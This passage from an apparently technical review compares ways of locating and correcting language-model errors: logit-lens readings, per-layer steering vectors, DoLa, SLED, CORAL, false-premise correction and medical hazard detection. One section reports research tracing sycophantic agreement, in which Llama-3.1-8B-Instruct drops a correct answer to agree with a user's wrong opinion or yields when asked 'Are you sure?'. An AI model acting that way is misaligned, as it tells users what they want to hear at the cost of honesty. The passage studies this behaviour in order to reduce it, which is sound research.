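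A reading that includes the later layers' response might be a better guide than the logit lens. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with the originals. They ran each pair on unrelated text and averaged the differences between their middle-layer hidden states. To read the resulting vector, they inserted it into a prompt that leads a model to repeat a word, and let the remaining layers process it. At the best token position, 20% to 80% of the top twenty tokens related to the subject of the fine-tuning, and the logit lens did less well. Adding the same vector also steered the fine-tuned models to write text resembling their training data. For example, a model trained to love cats responded to a request for a barista joke with "cozy cat coffee". They read and steered at the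 same layer, but they chose it in advance, so it may not be the best layer for either.

### A cause that precedes the readable answer

Even when the lens correctly shows the layer where an answer becomes the most likely one, the cause may lie in an earlier layer. Wang and colleagues patched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only at its last layer, so they couldn't show where a user's wrong opinion began to influence the answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, patched the same model at every layer.

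The experiment used multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but incorrectly when the user endorsed a particular wrong option. The lens showed roughly equal probabilities for the four answer letters up to layer 16. After that, the correct letter became the most probable on prompts without an opinion, and the user's letter became the most probable on prompts with one. Someone guided by these readings would intervene at about layer 17.

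Chen and colleagues then copied the last position's hidden state from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. They measured how much of the correct letter's lead this restored:

recovery at layer l = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion)

D is the correct letter's logit minus the logit of the user's letter. Recovery began to rise around layer 12. So the opinion was already affecting the eventual answer at layers where the lens showed no preference among the letters.

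A control without any opinion tested whether the patch was just transferring an answer that had formed early. It swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, which changes the letter the model should give, and patched in hidden states from the original question. Recovery stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped, so the information at layers 12 to 16 concerned the opinion and was not yet an answer.

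Individual attention heads showed the same separation. Heads at layer 17 and above mattered in both experiments, with effects that correlated at 0.85, so they apparently carry whichever answer the model is going to give. A few heads at earlier layers mattered only when the prompt included an opinion. Removing a small number of them eliminated most of the sycophantic answers and only slightly reduced accuracy on prompts without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads shared this role.

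Intervening at the first layers where the answer is readable would interfere with components the model also uses when it answers correctly. Intervening earlier can remove the opinion without affecting those components, but the lens doesn't show that the opinion is there.

The right component to change also depends on how the user applies pressure, so two conversations that end in the same kind of error could call for different interventions. When Chen and colleagues replaced multiple-choice questions with open trivia questions, eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same. Only four stayed the same when the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer. In that case, several other early heads strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer, and patching suggested that they helped suppress it.

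### What trained vectors do at different depths

Nadaf's study and the Gemma-2-2B study both compute their steering vectors by averaging hidden states, so a failure at some layer may only mean that averaging produced a poor vector there. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a separate vector for each layer. They trained each vector with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding correct solutions and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

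Vectors at most layers improved accuracy, many by similar amounts, which suggests that the choice of layer matters less when training can adapt the vector to it. When the model sampled its answers, no single-layer vector did as well as vectors trained at all layers together. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors at layers 23 and 24 did worse than those at neighbouring layers. Sinii and colleagues trace this to the normalization at the start of layer 25, an effect that a lens reading of the answer would not show.

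The last-layer vector in this model closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Because no layers come after it, the vector could only raise some tokens' logits and lower others. It raised the logit of "To" the most, and it mainly affected the first word of the solution. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about 75% of the vector's gain.

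"To" starts a sentence such as "To find the total", and the model then works out the solution in the tokens that follow. The lens can read this vector easily, but it shows a way of starting a reply, not the answer to any of these problems. A last-layer vector can help in this way when the model still has many tokens to write, but it can't help a model choose between Sydney and Canberra on one question and between physics and mathematics on the next, because it favours the same tokens every time.

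The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with "Step" in place of "To". Under greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector did worse because it also disturbs every later token, whereas the prefix affects only the start.

Moving the vector one layer earlier gave a larger gain. To find out why, the researchers let it bypass parts of the final layer in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. More than half of the gain remained when the vector bypassed attention, but when it bypassed the whole layer, the gain fell to roughly that of the last-layer vector. The extra gain therefore came largely from the last MLP's response to the vector. Reading the vector through the unembedding matrix leaves out this response.

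The last-layer vector also shifts the final hidden state in an unusual direction. The shifts from vectors at all the earlier layers had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 to each other, but the last-layer vector's shift had a similarity of only about 0.21 to those shifts. Results from the last layer are thus a poor guide to what steering does at other layers.

### Choosing the layer without a lens

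The best layer may not even be the same for every question. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, tested thirteen behaviours, with questions that each offered one answer showing the behaviour and one not showing it. They measured steerability, which is how quickly the preference for the first answer grows as one increases the steering strength:

steerability = slope of [log p(wanted answer) − log p(unwanted answer)] against α

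The baseline for each behaviour was a sweep that added the vector at every layer in turn and kept the layer with the highest average steerability. The best layer for an individual question was on average 3.8 layers away from this fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40. Choosing the best layer for every question would have raised steerability by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model. These gains include some luck, because they come from picking the best of dozens of layers after seeing the results.

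Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to choose the layer in advance from the text of the question. On new questions, steerability rose 19% in Llama, from 1.259 to 1.502, and 12% in Qwen, from 1.493 to 1.675. Both gains are well short of the hindsight figures. The share of questions on which steering pushed in the right direction rose from 75.4% to 84.6% in Llama and from 83.3% to 85.4% in Qwen. The method uses no lens readings, but it still needs a sweep to find the best layer for each question in the training set.

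Most of these questions concern personality traits and attitudes. TruthfulQA is closer to the problem of wrong answers, but the benefit there was less clear. In Llama, steerability with the same kind of vector rose from 0.715 to 0.830, but the share of questions that moved in the right direction rose only from 63.8% to 64.7%. The paper gives the same two steerability figures for Qwen, which looks like a copying error. Higher steerability also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, since a model's preference can move towards the true answer without reaching it.

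In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) tried to choose a layer without testing any. Their method uses the pairs of examples already needed to build the steering vector. At each layer, it puts the hidden states on a common scale, then subtracts the unwanted example's hidden state from the wanted one's. Each pair gives one point, and the layer's score is the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting all the points. The method picks the layer with the highest score, where the differences are most spread out.

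A single average represents widely scattered differences less well, so it is not obvious that spread should help. The table shows the average probability, in percent, of the wanted answer across six personality tasks when the researchers steered one layer. LayerNavigator, an earlier method, favors layers where the two groups are easy to separate and the differences point the same way. In the last column, TopoSteer scales every difference to the same length before computing the score.

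| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

On Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B, choosing a layer at random worked about as well as any method. Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, some of which steered two or three layers at once, but that count is for the equal-length version. The main version won seven and lost seven. This fits poorly with the theory behind the method, which holds that earlier methods fail because they ignore the lengths of the differences.

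They also compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, which learns to choose layers from the results of steering on labelled examples. W2S-Multi averaged 81.25%, against 78.90% for TopoSteer's main version. The equal-length version would have averaged 81.5%, but only because of a large lead on Qwen-3B. W2S-Multi beat it on the other four models. Choosing which version of TopoSteer to use would also require test results. TopoSteer saved a modest amount of time, taking 8.4 minutes on average for all six tasks, compared with 15.9 minutes for W2S-Multi.

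A plain sweep is therefore hard to beat when answers can be checked automatically. It tests the vector's actual effect, including how later layers respond, and works for both answer vectors and function vectors. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* estimates that its lens score needs about a thirtieth as much computation as a sweep for a 32-layer model. But the score also requires prompts with known answers, so it saves computing time but not labeling. It is most useful for narrowing down the layers to test when the vector is supposed to promote a particular token. For a vector meant to improve answers in general, the sweep should include early layers where the lens shows nothing, and several strengths at each layer. Testing five strengths at each of 32 layers gives 160 settings. The best setting will look better than it is on the questions used to choose it, so its accuracy needs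 to be measured on new ones.

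## Whether intervening at depth corrects more errors than adjusting the output

Even at its best layer, a steering vector may correct fewer errors than an adjustment to the model's final scores. Several methods use predictions decoded from earlier layers to raise or lower those scores without changing the hidden states. This can't make later layers retrieve a fact they would otherwise miss, but it also can't disturb the computation that produced the scores. Steering is worth using only if it corrects more errors than these methods do, after subtracting the correct answers it makes wrong.

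### Contrasting the last layer with an earlier one

The best-known of these methods is DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023. At each token, DoLa applies the logit lens to a set of earlier layers and picks the layer P whose distribution differs most from the final one. It then scores each token by how much its probability has grown since that layer:

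score(x) = log [ q_L(x) / q_P(x) ]

Here q_L is the final distribution and q_P the one at layer P. Only tokens whose final probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, usually 10%, stay in the running. A softmax then turns the scores back into probabilities. These are invented numbers for the capital of Australia:

| Token | Layer P | Final layer | Ratio | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
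| Sydney | 10% | 40% | 4 | 21% |
| Canberra | 2% | 30% | 15 | 79% |
| Melbourne | 0.1% | 3% | 30 | excluded |

"Canberra" overtakes "Sydney" because its probability grew fifteenfold rather than fourfold. The probability of "Melbourne" grew even more, but at 3% it is below the 4% cut-off. Without the cut-off, DoLa would often choose improbable tokens whose probability had started near zero.

DoLa favors tokens whose probability rises in the late layers, which helps if those layers add the fact and hurts if they suppress it. If "Canberra" had a probability of 50% and "Sydney" 20% at layer P, with the same final probabilities of 30% and 40%, the ratios of final to earlier probability would be 0.6 and 2, and DoLa would make the wrong answer, "Sydney", more likely. Li and colleagues' correction for images with misleading text does the opposite by mixing the earlier layer's logits back in, so the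 two methods can't both be right for the same error.

DoLa may rarely subtract a middle layer's answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, Gao found that DoLa picked layer 0 or 1 almost every time. Lens readings at that depth mostly reflect how common a word is or which token the model has just read. Dividing by them may mainly penalise words that the lens favours everywhere, which could improve accuracy without recovering any knowledge from the middle of the network.

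### Averaging over all the layers

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, describe Self Logits Evolution Decoding (SLED) as a weighted average of the distributions decoded from all the layers. In their example, which concerns the capital of British Columbia, SLED raises the probability of the correct "Victoria" and lowers that of the better-known "Vancouver".

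On this description, a high probability at an earlier layer raises a token's score. Say the final layer gives the wrong answer, "Vancouver", 60% and the right answer, "Victoria", 30%, while the earlier layers give them 20% and 50% on average. "Victoria" is then chosen if the earlier layers have more than half of the total weight. But if "Vancouver" were the right answer, the same weights would turn a correct answer into an error.

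Rashtchian and Juan also give an example in which six toys cost 10 tokens each, with 10% off for buying four or more. After "6 x 10", the ordinary model writes "= 60" and leaves out the discount. Many intermediate layers predict "x" instead of "=", and SLED uses their predictions to reach "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54". This is a less clear case of recovering a correct answer than it seems, because "6 x 10 = 60" is true and the model could still have applied the discount in the next step.

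Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED improved accuracy on two difficult datasets by up to 16% over both the original model and DoLa, while taking about 4% longer than DoLa. They tested models from the Gemma, GPT-OSS and Mistral families. The 16% is the largest gain, and it doesn't measure how many correct answers SLED made wrong.

### DoLa on ten models

The original DoLa study reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested it on ten models from seven families. They used TruthfulQA and FACTOR, a benchmark that asks a model to pick the correct continuation of a news text. For each model they reported the best of several settings, which favours DoLa. The table gives accuracy in percent:

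| Model | TruthfulQA, plain | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, plain | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 | 32 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 | 26 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 | 29 | 72 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 | 25 | 67 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 | 37 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 | 34 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 35 | 85 | 86 |
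| Qwen 2 72B | 44 | 39 | 82 | 82 |

On TruthfulQA, DoLa helped two models, left five unchanged and made three worse. Only the original Llama 7B gained clearly on both benchmarks, and some of its published gain came from a scoring mistake. The original study added up DoLa's raw scores over an answer's tokens as if they were log-probabilities, which can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. On a TruthfulQA measure that allows several correct answers, DoLa raised Llama 7B's published score from 0.41 to 0.64. When Da Silva and colleagues applied the softmax, they got 0.52.

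They also looked for the layer pattern that DoLa relies on. In the models they plotted, the correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities until a certain layer, and then both rose sharply at that same layer. DoLa ranks a correct token a above a wrong token b when

q_L(a) / q_L(b) > q_P(a) / q_P(b)

If the correct and wrong tokens are equally improbable at layer P, the right-hand side is 1, and DoLa does not change their order. DoLa can correct an error only if layer P favours the wrong token over the correct one more strongly than the final layer does.

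Da Silva and colleagues suspected that a second stage of pretraining, now common, might produce this pattern. But in OLMo, the only model whose training checkpoints they could examine, the late rise had already appeared after 100 billion tokens, early in the first stage.

Interventions inside the network didn't carry over reliably from one model to another either. The same study tested function vectors, here made by adding up the average outputs of selected attention heads, on up to 36 models and eleven tasks such as antonyms and translation. In only 20% of the combinations of model and task, adding the vector with default settings recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give. Searching over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52%, but with 50 test items per task, some of the increase is luck. These experiments tested whether the vector could induce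 a task rather than correct an error.

### Steering and DoLa on the same questions

Gao compared the two approaches directly on all 817 TruthfulQA questions. The steering method was contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference-of-means vector at each of ten layers. Accuracy is again the share of questions on which the true answer scores highest, in percent:

| Model | Plain | DoLa | Steering |
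|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.4 | 22.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 | 27.8 | 25.6 |

Steering did best on Llama and Mistral. DoLa led on Qwen by 18 questions, but the difference was not significant. Gao reports improvements as percentages of the starting score, so Llama's gain appears as 33.5%. That is a gain of 6.4 percentage points, or 52 questions, about 8% of those the model had got wrong. The 52 is a net gain, and Gao doesn't report how many right answers became wrong.

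The comparison favored steering over DoLa. Gao built the steering vectors from 256 TruthfulQA pairs. Unless these came from outside the 817 test questions, almost a third of the test questions were also used to build the vectors. On Qwen, Gao also tried eighteen combinations of strength and number of layers for steering but only three versions of DoLa, and reported the best result for each method on the same questions used to select it.

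It is also unclear how much this comparison shows about depth. Gao steered the layers where truthful and untruthful answers differed most in absolute size. In a separate analysis of Qwen2.5-7B, the five layers with the largest differences were the last five. Steering three or five layers, probably from among those five, changed the result by at most one question. The gains appeared only with ten layers, which probably included earlier ones but also meant adding more vectors.

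Gao recommends choosing between the methods by how often the correct token fails to surface before the last layer, with DoLa above roughly 80% and steering below. Only Qwen lies above that threshold, and its result wasn't significant. DoLa trailed steering by 4.3 points on Mistral and 6.0 on Llama, and led by 2.2 on Qwen. Gao calls this trend monotonic, but Llama's correct tokens surface later than Mistral's, so under a monotonic trend DoLa would have trailed by less on Llama than on Mistral.

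In another of Gao's experiments, multiplying the output of the final normalization by 1.2 raised Qwen's accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA from 21.8% to 24.4%, about three-quarters of the gain from steering. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of tokens, so the model would write the same text under greedy decoding. The benchmark result changes only because sharper distributions alter the total scores of whole answers. An improvement of a few points on this benchmark therefore needn't mean that the model would make fewer errors in its own replies.

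Worked examples in the prompt may help more than either method. Da Silva and colleagues put six questions with correct answers before each test question, and Mistral-7B scored 32% without any intervention, compared with 27.1% for the steered model in Gao's study. The two setups may differ in other ways, but an intervention isn't much use if a better prompt gives higher accuracy. In a preliminary test on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, both steering and DoLa lowered accuracy. Gao suggests that the settings need retuning for instruction-tuned models.

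### Making a model correct a false premise

The best evidence for intervening at a middle layer comes from a different kind of error, in which a model fails to correct a false premise that it corrects in a simpler request. For example, a user asks a model to describe the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008". The car launched in 2012, and a model asked this alone will usually say so. If the request adds that the text is for a literature review, must be in LaTeX and should contain nothing else, the same model may describe a 2008 launch. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested 300 such false premises on eight models. Of the premises that a model corrected when they stood alone, it left 19% to 90% uncorrected in at least one of up to ten longer requests. Like known-fact errors, these failures don't come from missing knowledge. However,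 some of the requests told the model to leave out disclaimers.

From 30 premises outside the test set, Chen and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector that points from the long prompts, which the model didn't correct, to the short ones, which it did. They scaled it to length 1 and added it with a strength of 10 at one layer of Qwen3.5-9B while the model wrote its reply. On 20 test prompts that the model had failed, the share it now corrected depended heavily on the layer:

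| Layer (of 0 to 31) | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 15% | 30% | 50% | 45% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

A random vector at layer 11 corrected 10%. With 20 prompts, layers 11 and 15 differ by one prompt, but the decline from 50% to 5% is too large to be noise.

Chen and colleagues conclude that late steering fails because the reply is already determined by then. The vectors may also have been too weak at the late layers. A second method in the same study finds the words that late layers attend to more than early layers do, which are mostly those of the false claim, and adds their average hidden state at the last position, only at layer 31. This too corrected 5% of the 20 prompts at a strength of 10, but it corrected 35% at a strength of 70. The two methods use different vectors, but a fair test of depth would still have tuned the strength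 separately at each layer.

On the full set of 134 prompts, Chen and colleagues compared both methods with DoLa and with an added instruction to check facts. They also gave the models 233 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to see what else the interventions changed. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, corrected | Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B, corrected | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro |
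|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 77.6 | 39.6 | 21.4 |
| Instruction | 20.5 | 78.9 | 38.1 | 20.6 |
| DoLa | 34.3 | 75.9 | 50.8 | 24.6 |
| Vector at layer 31 | 32.8 | 86.7 | 50.0 | 28.8 |
| Vector at layer 11 | 58.2 | 61.0 | 53.7 | 34.0 |

Qwen starts at zero because the researchers selected prompts that it had failed. They didn't select for Llama's failures, so Llama corrected many of the premises without help.

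Steering at a middle layer had a real advantage on Qwen. At layer 11, with a vector derived from separate examples, it corrected the answers to well over half of the prompts, while the two methods that act at or near the output corrected about a third. On Llama, the three methods didn't differ significantly.

The advantage on Qwen had a price. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by almost 17 points, although those questions contain no false premise. The exact figure is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues left out replies that reached the length limit, and a score from 233 questions has a margin of error of about five points. If we take it at face value, adding this vector to every prompt pays off only when more than about 22% of prompts are false-premise failures like those in the test set, since

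0.582 × 22% ≈ 0.166 × 78%

The study leaves out a second possible drawback. The vector points from long, detailed requests towards short questions, so it may make the model ignore formatting instructions or object to true claims. Testing the steered model on the same requests with correct premises would show how often it wrongly objects.

### Reading a middle layer and correcting the output

The best layer for correcting an error may be different from the layer that shows it best. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) read hidden states in the middle of the network but change only the final probabilities. They call this steering, although it leaves the model's own computation unchanged.

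CORAL works on multiple-choice questions. For each option j, the model reads the question together with that option, and a probe looks at the hidden states averaged over the option's tokens. The probe predicts how far the model's probability p_j is from what it should be:

r_j = 1 − p_j if option j is correct, and −p_j if it is not

CORAL subtracts the average prediction from each prediction, so that the corrections sum to zero, and adds the result to p_j. It then sets any negative values to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives four options 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, and the probe's corrections are −20, +20, 0 and 0 points. The new probabilities are 20%, 55%, 15% and 10%, and the second option wins. If the model had given the first option 80% and the second 10%, the same corrections would not have changed its answer, so the size of the model's lead limits which answers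 CORAL can overturn.

In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, probes at layers 17 to 21 gave the best results. Those at layers 0 to 6 made accuracy worse than with no correction. Miao and colleagues compared CORAL with inference-time intervention, which adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. The table shows accuracy in percent on three benchmarks that also supplied training questions for the probes:

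| Benchmark | Model | No intervention | Vectors at attention heads | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral-7B | 61.3 | 59.0 | 64.2 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| MMLU | DeepSeek-7B | 50.8 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| RACE | Mistral-7B | 61.4 | 61.5 | 74.9 |
| RACE | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 71.0 |
| RACE | DeepSeek-7B | 55.7 | 55.6 | 73.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | 73.7 | 66.7 | 74.4 |
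| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.7 | 78.6 | 85.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | DeepSeek-7B | 70.5 | 63.8 | 72.2 |

Changing the output worked better than changing the hidden states in every row. The gains ranged from less than a point on CommonsenseQA for two of the models to 17 points on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. They also carried over to benchmarks the probe was not trained on. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 73.5%.

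The comparison isn't entirely fair to steering. CORAL trains its probe on 8,000 or more labelled questions to predict correctness, whereas inference-time intervention uses a few fixed vectors and targets truthfulness. CORAL's probe also scores answers supplied to it, so its success, like the results in *Inside-Out*, shows that the model can recognize a correct answer, not that the middle layers produce one unaided. CORAL also works only when a question comes with a list of options.

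Miao and colleagues also looked for single features that affect correctness, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of many features, only some of which are active at once. Removing any one of 300 candidate features hardly changed accuracy, and steering with the 128 most helpful ones lowered it by 0.12 points. A probe can combine many weak signals to predict whether an option is correct, but the remaining layers may not respond to those signals when a steering vector adds them back.

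### A test that counts broken answers

*Interpretability without actionability* reports both sides of the ledger. Its 400 messages from or about patients include 144 hazardous ones, of which Qwen 2.5 7B recognized 65. Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, missed 85 of the 132 hazards in a subset of messages that a physician had written. The study used four methods, one of them on Steerling and three on Qwen, to try to correct the missed cases:

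| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features at layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
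| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Of the interventions on Steerling's hazard concepts, switching them off worked best, though it should have made the model miss more hazards. Switching off random concepts worked about as well, so the effect seems to come from disturbing the model rather than correcting it. The vectors in Qwen did better than random ones, but only at high strengths, and the best of them corrected only 19 of the 79 missed hazards.

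The autoencoder result is the most extreme case of steering failing to change a model's answers. The study fixed the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average level in detected cases, and then at twice that level. Neither setting changed any hazard case from missed to detected, or from detected to missed. The study suggests that later layers compensated. Later layers do weaken many edits, but it would be surprising if they cancelled the effect in every case. The edit may instead have been too small, or may not have been applied at all. Comparing the hidden states just after layer 14 with and without the edit would distinguish these explanations.

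The other studies found less extreme resistance. Chen and colleagues corrected 15% of the 20 prompts with a strength of 2 at layer 11, and 55% with a strength of 15. At 30, corrections fell to 40% and the replies became repetitive. For Llama-3.1-8B, they settled on a strength of 3 instead of 10. A vector that has no effect at one strength may therefore work at another, and a strength that is useful on one model can be too high for another.

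The study's main conclusion is that Qwen represents hazards almost perfectly but fails to act on them. A probe reached an AUC of 0.982, while the model detected 45% of the hazards. But 132 of the 144 hazardous messages came from the physician-written set, and 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognized which set a message came from would reach an AUC of 0.83, so the probe may have relied partly on the style of the messages.

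The study also overstates the model's failures. It counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained certain keywords, which missed replies such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined count raised detection from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards had been detected. Some of the 19 corrections may therefore be changes only in wording. The study built its vectors from the same 144 cases it tested them on, which would make steering look better than it is.

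The table also leaves out the 256 harmless messages. A model that called every message an emergency would correct all 79 missed hazards and keep all 65 detections, but it would be useless. The vector at layer 23 points from missed hazards towards detected ones, so it could work partly by making the model more likely to call any message an emergency. Qwen already raised 40 false alarms without steering, and whether steering helps overall depends on how many more it adds.

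### When an intervention pays

If a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, an intervention that fixes 20% of the errors and breaks 5% of the correct answers fixes 60 and breaks 35, for a net gain of 25. Accuracy rises only from 70% to 72.5%, because the broken answers offset more than half of the fixes. These rates are close to the best result in the hazard study, where the vector fixed 24% of the errors and broke 6% of the correct answers.

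If e is the model's error rate, f the share of errors fixed and b the share of correct answers broken, the intervention helps when

e / (1 − e) > b / f

If an intervention fixes f = 20% of wrong answers and breaks b = 5% of right ones, it raises accuracy only when the model is wrong on more than 20% of questions. For a model that gets 900 of 1,000 right, it fixes 20 answers and breaks 45. An intervention that helps a weak model can therefore harm a stronger one, even if f and b are the same for both.

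The obvious remedy is to intervene only when the answer is likely to be wrong. Since nobody has the correct answer at that point, the rule has to rely on other signs, such as the output token's probability across layers, as Jiang and colleagues' classifier did. Consider a detector that flags 70% of errors and 20% of correct answers, and assume that flagged answers respond to steering like the rest:

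| | Fixed | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 errors, steering every answer | 60 | 35 | +25 |
| 300 errors, steering flagged answers | 42 | 7 | +35 |
| 100 errors, steering every answer | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| 100 errors, steering flagged answers | 14 | 9 | +5 |

The detector matters most for the more accurate model, where it turns a loss into a small gain. Real gains would probably be smaller, because the correct answers a detector flags tend to be uncertain ones, which steering more easily turns into errors.

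*Interpretability without actionability* suggests using a probe to flag cases for a person to review instead of using it to steer the model. With 300 errors in 1,000 answers, this detector would flag 350 answers, 210 of them wrong. A reviewer who judged every flagged answer correctly would fix all 210, five times as many as steering fixes, without breaking any correct ones. However, the reviewer would have to check all 350.
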